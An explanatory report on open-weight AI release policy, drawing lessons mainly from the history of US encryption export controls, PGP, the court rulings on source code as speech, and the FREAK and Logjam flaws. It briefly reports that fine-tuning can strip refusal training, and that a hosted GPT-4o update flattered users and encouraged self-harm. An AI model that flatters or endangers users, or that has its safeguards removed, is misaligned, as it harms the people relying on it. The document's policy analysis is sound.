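# What the spread of earlier scientific software tells us about releasing AI model weights

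## Open release, and how past software can serve as evidence

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained numerical parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have published such models, as have Meta and OpenAI in the United States. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how far publication should go, because the same model can help both a hospital's programmers and a gang of extortionists. Software with both legitimate and harmful uses is called dual-use, and it is much older than modern AI. Encryption programs, genome databases, protein-prediction programs, security-testing tools and the physics codes of weapons laboratories all raised the question of who should have a copy. Their histories provide uneven evidence about the effects of open release.

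The question is pressing in late 2026 because open-weight models trail by months the best closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), so a rule in one country would leave many of them in circulation. Lawyers and policy writers are already arguing over remedies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) considers export controls, which are laws requiring a government licence before a listed item or information goes to foreign countries or persons. *Where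 the Weight Lies* (Meyers 2026) considers whether a government could carry out a ban.

### What it means to publish a model's weights

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that they determine how the model behaves by setting how much each part of its input counts. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. But after training, the weights are just files. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on a single hard drive.

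A hosted model's weights stay on computers that the developer controls. Users send requests through a chatbot, or from another program through an application programming interface (API), and receive only the output. The developer can log or filter requests, ban an account, change the model or switch it off. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own machine or a rented one, where the developer can do none of these things. They can also alter the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, but it can also undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

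*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI products. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August, because there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing copies they already have.

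In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the files and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where programmers share code and models, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts removing model weights from the big hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, although motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere. The same distinction matters for older software. A restriction may do little to stop sophisticated misusers, who have the means to obtain something equivalent, but it may still stop many opportunistic ones, who act only when access is easy.

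### From hosted access to open code and data

Developers have several options between keeping a model private and publishing it in full. The table adapts the scale in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and adds the powers the developer keeps under each option.

| Form of access | What a user can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted application | Use the model through one website or app | Monitor use, add filters, change or withdraw the model |
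| API | Build the model into other programs | The same |
| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model within the developer's limits | The same, and restrict the kinds of adaptation |
| Open weights | Download, run, modify and pass on the model | Publish new versions, and try to enforce a licence |
| Open weights, code and data | Also study the training, and repeat it given enough computing power | Publish new versions |

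Models can only move down this table. A company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. The host of a closed model can also fix a fault for every user at once, whereas the publisher of an open one can only offer a corrected version and hope that people install it.

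Staged release means giving a tool first to selected users, often defenders, and later to the public. For AI models, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes how a developer might first open an API to trusted partners or the public, look for dangerous capabilities, perhaps do more safety training, and publish the weights only if confident that they pose minimal systemic risk. The early stages give the developer information and time, but publishing the weights is still irreversible.

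Most open-weight models are not open source, though journalists and companies often call them that. The usual release leaves out the training code and data, and the licence may impose conditions that open-source licences do not. Kimi K3's licence, for instance, requires a company that sells access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group's revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Programmers can read and correct source code line by line, which is hard to do with weights, and without the data and training code outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still do a lot by testing and altering it, but the old argument for open-source software, that many readers will find the bugs, only partly applies.

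### Diffusion, complements and substitutes

Diffusion is the spread of a tool from its makers to other users, including the time each group needs to use it effectively. That time matters because anyone with a good connection can download Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes, but few people own machines that can run the model. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the very largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, since running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

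Hardware and expertise are complements, meaning other things a user needs before the tool is useful. A laboratory or a private dataset can also be a complement. Some complements are easy to buy. On the day K3 was released, Willison found seven companies already renting access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Renters don't need the hardware, but renting restores some oversight, because the host knows which model its customers are using and can agree with the developer to watch for abuse.

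Complements are also where downstream controls can act, meaning safeguards placed after the software, such as patching vulnerable systems or screening orders for synthetic DNA. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an essay against restricting open models, points to the security firms that fix software vulnerabilities and to the fertiliser vendors and synthetic-biology services that control the precursors of weapons. The older tools differ a good deal in whether such controls are strong enough.

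A substitute is a tool that gives users much the same capability as one that is withheld. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI looked for substitutes by comparing the model's biological and hacking capabilities with those of models already available, including the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI reasoned that because it would have little power to intervene after release, it should give more weight than before to the harm its model would add to what existing technology allowed.

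### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for assessing this risk, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst first names the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have. The analyst then establishes how much of this harm occurs without open models and what defences already exist. After that, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, considers how easily new defences could counter any added harm, and finally states the uncertainties and assumptions.

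Kapoor and colleagues used these six steps to assess seven published studies of misuse and judged six of the studies incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be correct, but cannot establish by itself that open models made things worse. In their own two trial analyses, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. They judged the second risk considerable because a fine-tuned open model let people with no photo-editing skill produce such images on a laptop or phone.

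These verdicts date from February 2024, and the one on vulnerabilities should be reconsidered. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The result, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, demonstrates a capability but doesn't show a rise in crime.

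Counting misuse is a poor way to measure the effect of a release, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in an ordinary year 100 attackers break into company networks with an old tool and do $10,000 of damage each, $1 million in all. Someone then publishes a better tool. The next year there are 110 attacks, 50 with the old tool and 60 with the new one, and each attack with the new tool does $12,000 of damage. An investigator who counts misuse of the new tool will report 60 attacks and $720,000 of damage, although total attacks rose by only 10 and total damage by $220,000.

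But 50 of those 60 attackers switched from the old tool and would have kept using it without the release. The other ten are newcomers who would not have attacked. Total damage in the second year is 50 × $10,000 from the old tool plus 60 × $12,000 from the new one, or $1.22 million. The release therefore caused ten extra attacks and $220,000 of extra damage, less than a third of the investigator's figure. Now suppose that defenders had also used the new tool on their own networks and prevented 22 of the attacks with the old one. The release would then have added no damage, although the misuse count would still be 60.

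The $1 million is the weak point in the calculation. It has to be estimated, because nobody can observe what would have happened that year if the tool had stayed private. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without AI from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, then adds the models. This baseline is easier to estimate for some older software because there are records from the years before release.

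The choice of baseline can also mislead. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a comparison with the world before modern AI from a comparison with the most dangerous models already released. If ten new tools in a row each added ten attacks a year to the invented example, each would look tolerable compared with the one before it, but together they would double the number of attacks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens this to the boiling frog. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes a more sudden version, in which one company lowers its safeguards and many others that measure themselves against it immediately do the same. A fair comparison for a tool in a series therefore includes what users had before the series began.

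Deciding whether to release a model also requires weighing the benefits against the marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to do this, that it leaves out what society loses when a developer does not release, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Three questions for every case

Three questions follow from these definitions, and they apply to each of the older tools as well as to AI models.

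1. Who got the tool, and when? The answer needs separate dates for scientists, firms, defenders and wrongdoers, and, where a restriction existed, the delay it imposed on each. A delay that holds back attackers is worth more if defenders use the time, a point to which the comparison of the cases gives a formal model. Download counts help less than one might hope. Casper and colleagues note how hard it is to trace the spread and use of open-weight models, and a program copied from disk to disk left even fewer traces.

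2. What could they have used instead? This depends on the user. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes potential attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and patience. An intelligence agency that cannot get a program may write its own. A lone amateur may have no alternative at all.

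3. What has anyone measured about benefit and harm? Citations and downloads measure adoption. A shorter research project, a prevented theft or a successful break-in is an outcome, and outcomes are much scarcer in the record. Even a well-measured outcome says little about the release until one knows what people would have used without it.

### The choice of cases, and the bias that remains

The most important similarity between the older tools and model weights is that copying them costs almost nothing and nobody can recall the copies. All of the older tools have serious legitimate users and at least a plausible harmful use. Policies toward them also varied somewhat, so they can provide evidence about restriction as well as open release. The United States put encryption software under export controls for years, and weapons laboratories released some physics codes while restricting others.

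The set is still far from a random sample. Most famous tools were released and did well. Programs that were kept secret have few users and no citations, and those that were released and failed have hardly more, so a collection of well-known cases will make release look better than it typically is. Including restricted codes corrects for this a little, but nothing corrects for programs whose existence is still secret.

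The benefits of a tool are also reported more often than its harms. Scientists publish what they achieve with a tool and name it in their methods, while criminals hide their use of it and victims often prefer not to report what happened. Even for current AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, for most risks, there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe the harms are. But some harms of restriction go unrecorded as well, because a study that was prevented produces no paper and a firm that gave up waiting for a licence seldom appears in statistics.

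A record without disasters is hard to interpret because it can rule out a high yearly risk but not a low one. Suppose a tool has been public for thirty years without a disaster. If the yearly risk were 20 per cent, the chance of such a record would be about 0.1 per cent (0.8³⁰), so the record all but rules out a risk that high. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the chance would be about 55 per cent (0.98³⁰). The record therefore cannot distinguish a safe tool from one with a 2 per cent yearly risk, which would be intolerable if the disaster were large enough.

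The arithmetic also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is no longer true when a tool becomes more capable. Özcan and colleagues argue similarly that the absence so far of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models is not evidence of safety while capabilities are still increasing. These models have also gone without such misuse for far less than thirty years.

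## Encryption software under United States export controls, 1976 to 2000

Until the 1970s, strong encryption belonged almost entirely to governments and militaries. Academics and companies then began to publish their own methods, and for more than twenty years the United States tried to slow the spread of the resulting programs by treating them as munitions. It abandoned most of the effort in January 2000. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) presents this history as a vindication of the people who opposed the controls, but the evidence on whether the controls worked is more mixed.

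### What encryption does

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number that an algorithm combines with the text. In symmetric encryption the sender and the receiver use the same key, so one of them has to get it to the other secretly in advance. An embassy can send the key by courier, but an online shop can't do that for every new customer.

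In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption, which lets two strangers write to each other in secret over a tapped line without first sharing a secret key. Each user has two linked keys and gives one, the public key, to anyone who wants it. Other people encrypt messages with the public key, and only the matching private key decrypts them.

A toy example of RSA, a widely used public-key method, shows how a key can be public without revealing the secret. The receiver picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power of a private exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. The receiver works out the 7 from the two primes, using the fact that 7 times the public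 exponent is 21, one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the 7 too, but real keys use a product hundreds of digits long, which is extremely hard to split.

Public-key cryptography is slow, so programs typically use it only to agree on a new symmetric key, and then encrypt the message with that key. A government can weaken such a program by limiting the length of either key, and the United States limited both.

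If a symmetric algorithm is well designed, an attacker can do no better than try one key after another. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, has a 56-bit key, so searching all its keys takes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as long as searching all 40-bit keys.

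In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a 40-bit encryption key in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had ordered from a committee of outside experts, describes the search. The computer tested about 830,000 keys a second, so it would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key. An intelligence agency with a million times the computing power could have tried every 56-bit key in a day. Neither could have found a 128-bit key this way in any practical amount of time.

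### Two lists and a 40-bit limit

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, at first tried to control cryptographic research. Diffie and Landau (2000) recount in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the agency hoped a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal restraints on research and publication. The committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for an opinion. The government then concentrated on exports, where it already had legal powers.

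Americans could buy, use and import any encryption they liked, but one of two lists governed its export. The State Department ran the Munitions List, which covered weapons and, until 1983, all cryptography. The Commerce Department ran the Commerce Control List, which covered dual-use goods. Companies fought hard to get their products onto the Commerce list because its rules were looser.

An exporter of an item on the Munitions List generally needed a licence specific to the product and customer. The State Department could take as long as it wished to decide, refuse on grounds as general as the national interest, and ignore equivalent foreign products. No court could review its decision. A product on the Commerce Department's list could usually ship without further approval after one government review. If it did need a licence, officials had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds to refuse,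 and by law had to consider whether foreigners could get a substitute elsewhere.

Case-by-case licensing suited arms dealers better than software companies. Diffie and Landau point out that approval could take weeks or months, often longer than a business allowed for buying even a major system. The exporter also had to name the final customer, but software firms sold through resellers who might not know their customers' names or might refuse to share them.

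The government made exceptions where it saw a strong civilian need. Banks could get encryption of any strength for money transactions. Programs that only checked a user's identity, or checked that nobody had altered a file, went to the Commerce Department's list. Foreign subsidiaries of US firms could generally get a licence for strong products. But the exceptions had gaps. The National Research Council heard of a break-in at a multinational's office in China, where the intruders apparently copied computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the site belonged to a Chinese company and so did not easily qualify.

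In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software industry agreed on a shortcut for moving mass-market programs to the Commerce list. A program qualified if it used RC2 or RC4, two algorithms from RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key. If it used public-key encryption to exchange that key, the public key could be no longer than 512 bits. The two limits are not comparable, because an attacker can break a public key with mathematics such as factoring a large number, which takes far less work than trying every value. Usually only the compiled program, the version a computer runs, moved to the Commerce list, while the source code, which programmers read and edit, stayed on the Munitions List.

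The National Research Council's committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit on exported encryption keys and thought it was most likely a political compromise. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days. The message was a mock order to the online shop of Netscape, the maker of the leading web browser. Six months later an MIT student did the same with one machine.

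Yet even 40-bit encryption would have caused the NSA trouble if enough people had used it. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. When few people encrypt, the equipment records encrypted messages because they stand out. If even a few per cent of the world's traffic were encrypted, however weakly, the equipment could no longer sort messages by content, and its disks would fill with messages that somebody would have to decrypt before sorting them. The NSA therefore had an interest in how many people used encryption as well as in how strong it was.

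### PGP and the book exception

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). It combined well-known public methods and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. People uploaded it only to sites in the United States, according to Kehl and colleagues, but foreign users soon had copies. The government regarded posting a program on the internet as exporting it, and the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years. During the investigation, a federal grand jury in San Jose considered the case for more than a year. The government then dropped the case without giving a reason.

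Diffie and Landau suspect that this was partly because MIT Press had published PGP's complete source code as a printed book, in a typeface that scanners read easily. Anyone abroad could buy the book, scan the pages and compile the program. The government never tried to stop this. It would have had to argue that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, did not protect a printed book.

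In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it. The department allowed the book but classified the disk as a munition. Karn sued, and a judge dismissed his claims in 1996. At the end of that year, the Commerce Department issued rules that kept the exemption for print but reserved a right to restrict pages that were easy to scan.

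Export controls can affect an individual and a company differently. Zimmermann had no export sales to lose, and the government could not recall the copies of PGP already abroad. A company such as Microsoft complied because the government could target its offices, customers and licences.

### Bernstein, Junger and source code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly as a political argument. The government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code from which nobody can recover the original. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd and wanted to show that a hash function could serve as the core of an encryption method. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four pages and could not encrypt anything until a user added a hash function. The State Department nevertheless told him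 he needed a licence to publish the code, the academic paper describing it, and instructions in English. It said the paper was unrestricted only after Bernstein had sued.

Bernstein won at first. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled that source code was speech, and she later held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before publishing). In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three appeal judges agreed with her result. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code also operates a machine, but the two judges answered that this function does not remove the protection that expression would otherwise have.

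The judges in Bernstein's case objected mostly to the licensing system's procedures. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard that hardly limited them. They had to decide within 90 days or refer the case to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The opinion therefore left room for a narrower licensing scheme with clear criteria, deadlines and judicial review. It also left open whether compiled programs count as speech, because the case concerned only source code.

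The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the court ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew the first opinion. The rehearing never took place, because the government changed its regulations in January 2000 and the court sent the case back to Judge Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. According to *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a history of the case in the litigation database Clearinghouse, Patel held in 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing, the personal stake required to sue.

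Peter Junger's lawsuit led to the appeal ruling that survived. Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, and wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code without a licence, but would need one for the electronic version if it contained controlled software. A district court ruled against him, reasoning that the function of source code outweighs its expressive content.

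In *Junger v. Daley* (April 2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed the lower court's judgment and held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it said that what code can do matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would directly reduce it. National security could outweigh free speech, but the evidence did not settle whether it did in this case. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider under the new regulations.

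Neither case ruled out all government restrictions on publishing a program. They set a precedent in one group of states that source code is protected speech, but did not settle whether the old controls would have survived a full test in court. Diffie and Landau think the government was delighted when Bernstein's case ended, because it feared that the Supreme Court would strike down controls on source code altogether. The policy discussion covers the dispute over whether any of this reasoning extends to model weights.

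### From key escrow to near-free export

The government first tried to make strong encryption acceptable by keeping a way to decrypt it. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which used an 80-bit key, with federal agencies holding a copy of each key. Hardly anyone bought it. Officials then offered looser export rules to companies that built "key recovery" into their products, so that an authorised third party could retrieve the key. The table follows the accounts of Kehl and colleagues and of Diffie and Landau.

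| Date | What changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | The President moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Control List | Licences, and many of the same officials, who moved from the State Department |
| 1997 and 1998 | Companies could export DES products, with 56-bit keys, quite freely | A promise to develop key recovery |
| September 1998 | Companies could export 56-bit products without that promise | Limits on longer keys, except for favoured uses such as banking and health records |
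| September 1999 | The White House announced that key length would cease to be the main test | The old rules, until new ones took effect |
| January 2000 | Companies could sell products with keys of any length to most private customers abroad | A single government review, limits on sales to foreign governments, and bans on sales to sanctioned countries |
| July 2000 | Companies no longer needed licences for the European Union and nine other countries | A technical review, without waiting for its result |

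Under the rules of January 2000, a programmer who posted encryption source code on the web for anyone to download had only to notify the Commerce Department. This applied even if the author kept the right to charge for commercial use, although selling a commercial licence to a foreign customer still required approval. The legal status of PGP and similar programs was no longer unclear.

Several pressures produced the change, and they are hard to rank. The internet created demand for encryption that the government could not ignore. A bill to loosen the controls gained 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority, and was heading for the floor when the White House announced its own reform. European governments were moving toward free trade in encryption, partly out of anger at evidence of American eavesdropping on their companies. The US military wanted to save money by buying commercial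 software, but that software would not be secure enough for military use as long as manufacturers designed it to comply with the export controls.

Open-source software also weakened export controls. Diffie and Landau argue that the controls assumed a finished product from an identifiable manufacturer, which the government could license or refuse. Open-source projects, run by loose groups of programmers in many countries, did not fit that assumption. If an open-source operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it far more easily than they could to a closed product.

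### Did the controls fail?

Whether the controls worked depends first on what they were for. The National Research Council's committee, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that they served two main purposes: to delay the spread and use of strong encryption, and to let the government watch and influence what industry developed, since every exporter had to explain its product to officials. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign messages would shrink in the long run whatever they did. An early spread of strong encryption would therefore count as a failure of the first purpose, but its eventual spread does not.

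*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) provides the fullest evidence that encryption software spread early outside the United States. The survey, based at George Washington University, identified 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of these, about a fifth, used algorithms that allow longer keys than DES. The researchers found most of the new entries by searching the web. They also posted a request for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, and went through trade magazines and buyers' guides.

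Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. Two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, a software company. These interests don't undermine the count much, because an appendix names the products, so anyone can check them. A bigger limitation is that the survey did not measure sales or use, so a free program with fifty users counts the same as a product used in half of Europe's banks.

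A product that uses a strong algorithm can also be insecure because of other flaws. The National Research Council's committee had read the brochures and manuals for some foreign programs listed in an earlier version of the same survey, and found elementary mistakes. A British program accepted a one-character key. A Danish one used DES but restricted the characters users could type, so many users would end up with keys of less than 40 bits. The committee had no reason to think American products of the same kind were better on average, and Hoffman and colleagues also judged their quality comparable.

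Still, some of the foreign products were real substitutes. A US government advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat, a German company founded four years earlier, had taken half of the European internet banking market. Brokat had started by offering stronger encryption than German banks could obtain in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Baltimore Technologies, an Anglo-Irish firm, sold a program that took the traffic of a 40-bit American browser and encrypted it again with a 128-bit key. By the late 1990s, a foreign company that knew it needed strong encryption could buy it.

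Most people use whatever encryption their email program or browser contains, so they get strong encryption only if the makers of general-purpose software build it in. In the mid-1990s almost all the important makers were American, and more than half of world sales in information technology came from the United States. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose program with encryption from any foreign manufacturer. Hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download a separate encryption program such as PGP, but the National Research Council's committee thought that such programs threatened interception less than built-in encryption did, because they were inconvenient and so used less often. Companies also hesitated to rely on free software that had no established vendor.

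The controls also held back the use of strong encryption inside the United States. American computer companies made about half their sales abroad, and many sold the weak version of a product everywhere to avoid marketing and supporting two. Netscape limited the downloadable version of its browser to 40-bit keys, because foreigners could download it too, and sold a stronger version in shops. Most Americans took the download. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not.

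Diffie and Landau had this domestic effect in mind when they wrote that export control proved "remarkably effective in diminishing the use of cryptography", at home as well as abroad. Their judgement needs some care, because Diffie had helped to invent public-key encryption and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from freer exports. Opponents of the controls could use the domestic effect as an argument, since it meant that a policy aimed at foreigners also burdened American users. But opponents also often claimed that the controls were useless, and Diffie and Landau weakened that claim by concluding that the policy had succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

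The National Research Council's committee found that the controls had a "nontrivial" effect but warned against attributing all of the delay to them. Few people used encryption in the United States either, where it was legal at any strength, so ignorance of security and lack of interest must explain part of the low use abroad. But the export rules may also have weakened the products sold in the United States, so low use there could itself be partly an effect of the controls. No country with a large software industry and no controls is available for comparison, so nobody can say with confidence whether the controls caused one year of delay or ten.

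The controls did not delay major powers, which designed their own encryption. The committee noted that the governments that most worried Washington were the least likely to refrain from pirating American software. Alan Davidson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigned for online privacy, complained to Congress that criminals and terrorists could already obtain the strongest encryption while law-abiding people lacked it in ordinary products. He was right about access, but he overlooked that intelligence targets also use ordinary products. Supporters of the controls pointed out that a significant share of the traffic intercepted worldwide was still unencrypted. The controls may therefore have kept working against people who did not bother to evade them, even though sophisticated users easily could.

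The delay also harmed defenders, because encryption is mainly a protective technology. Businesses and private users went without it when they could have been using it to secure themselves. Scientists were affected too. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program that checks the identity of users on a network, removed all of its encryption code to avoid breaking the rules, although officials had not meant to restrict programs of that kind.

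Estimates of the cost to industry are weak. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, projected in 1998 that the controls would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The range was very wide, and the policy changed before anyone could test the forecast. The institute also said that the controls had had no discernible effect on national security, but the results of interception are secret, so it could hardly have known. For the same reason, outsiders cannot compare the value of the delay with its cost.

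### Export-grade encryption in 2015

One harm from the export controls could be measured only later. Web browsers and websites agree on how to encrypt a connection by following a protocol, originally SSL and now its successor, TLS. In the 1990s, its designers had to support both American browsers, which could use strong encryption, and exported ones, which could not. They included a deliberately weak "export-grade" option, with public keys no longer than 512 bits, so that websites could still serve the exported browsers. After the United States relaxed its rules, most engineers stopped using the option, but many left it in their software so that old programs would keep working.

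In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, for "Factoring attack on RSA-EXPORT Keys". Faulty software on Android and Apple devices could let an attacker force a connection to use the old export-grade 512-bit RSA keys, which by then took only hours to break. After breaking a key, the attacker could steal passwords and other personal information. The flaw had existed for more than a decade and, according to reports at the time, affected hundreds of thousands or millions of websites.

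A related flaw, Logjam, followed in May. It involved Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found the flaw in the design of TLS itself, so it affected all modern browsers. They reported that 8.4 per cent of the top million web domains were initially vulnerable, as were 14.8 per cent of the scanned mail servers using one common encrypted protocol.

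*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019), a later version of the paper, gives the 8.4 per cent figure for websites as a share of the 539,000 sites among the top million domains that offered encrypted connections. That makes about 45,000 sites rather than 84,000. More than nine-tenths of them used one of two export-grade settings that came with the web-server program Apache or its encryption module. Many of their operators probably installed popular software that still contained weak encryption, without ever deciding to keep it.

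Kehl and colleagues call FREAK and Logjam a direct result of the decision to split encryption into domestic and export grades. The 512-bit option does come from the export rules, but FREAK also required a programming error and Logjam a design error. In both cases, operators had left the obsolete option switched on for fifteen years. The published figures count exposed sites rather than victims, so they don't show how often anyone exploited the flaws.

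A company or government can drop a restriction in a day, as the United States nearly did in January 2000, but it cannot recall the software that the restriction weakened, just as Zimmermann could not have recalled PGP. After Logjam became public, the major browsers began to reject keys as short as those the 1992 agreement had required.

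## Encryption after the controls: commerce, privacy and crime

Opponents of the export controls expected that ending them would make commerce safer and communication more private. Officials who had defended the controls expected to lose wiretaps. Both groups were partly right, but many of the effects took more than a decade to appear, and it is hard to say how many the January 2000 rule change caused.

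### Slow adoption

When researchers scanned the web's top million domains for the Logjam flaw in 2015, only a little more than half offered encrypted connections, fifteen years after the United States had freed most encryption exports. In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, Meredith Whittaker (2024), president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, credits much of the later growth to Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed the NSA's mass surveillance in 2013. In her account, technology companies tried to win back their customers' trust by making more use of HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, and by building strong encryption into the iPhone and Android operating systems. The export reform had made it possible to sell such products worldwide without making companies want to build them.

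Businesses were also slow to adopt stronger encryption. In 2001 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) to replace DES. Anyone could use AES, which has keys of at least 128 bits. Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018), in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996‐2017*, asked companies when they had switched. On average, private firms first used AES in a data centre in 2010 and converted their last one in 2014. Many had seen no urgent need for anything stronger than triple DES, which applies the old algorithm three times. More than three-quarters said that switching required significant new hardware or software.

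DES had also spread slowly. *The Economic Impacts of NIST's Data Encryption Standard (DES) Program* (Leech and Chinworth, 2001) cites a manufacturer who observed in 1992 that, after sixteen years, large corporations had only recently begun to understand its value. No law stopped an American company from using either standard at home, so these delays support the National Research Council's warning against blaming the export controls for all the slow uptake.

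### Putting a price on a standard

The best-known estimates of encryption's economic benefits come from these two studies, which NIST commissioned to evaluate its own work. They estimate only what the economy gained because NIST set a standard early, not all that it gained from encryption.

For DES, Leech and Chinworth first tried to survey the industry. People at companies that had been active in the 1970s could not remember enough to answer. A second survey, of about 45 people at some 40 companies, produced no useful responses. They then used Federal Reserve data on what banks spent to process deposits and withdrawals. They reasoned that without secure encryption customers would have kept using paper, so each electronic transaction saved the bank the difference in cost between the two.

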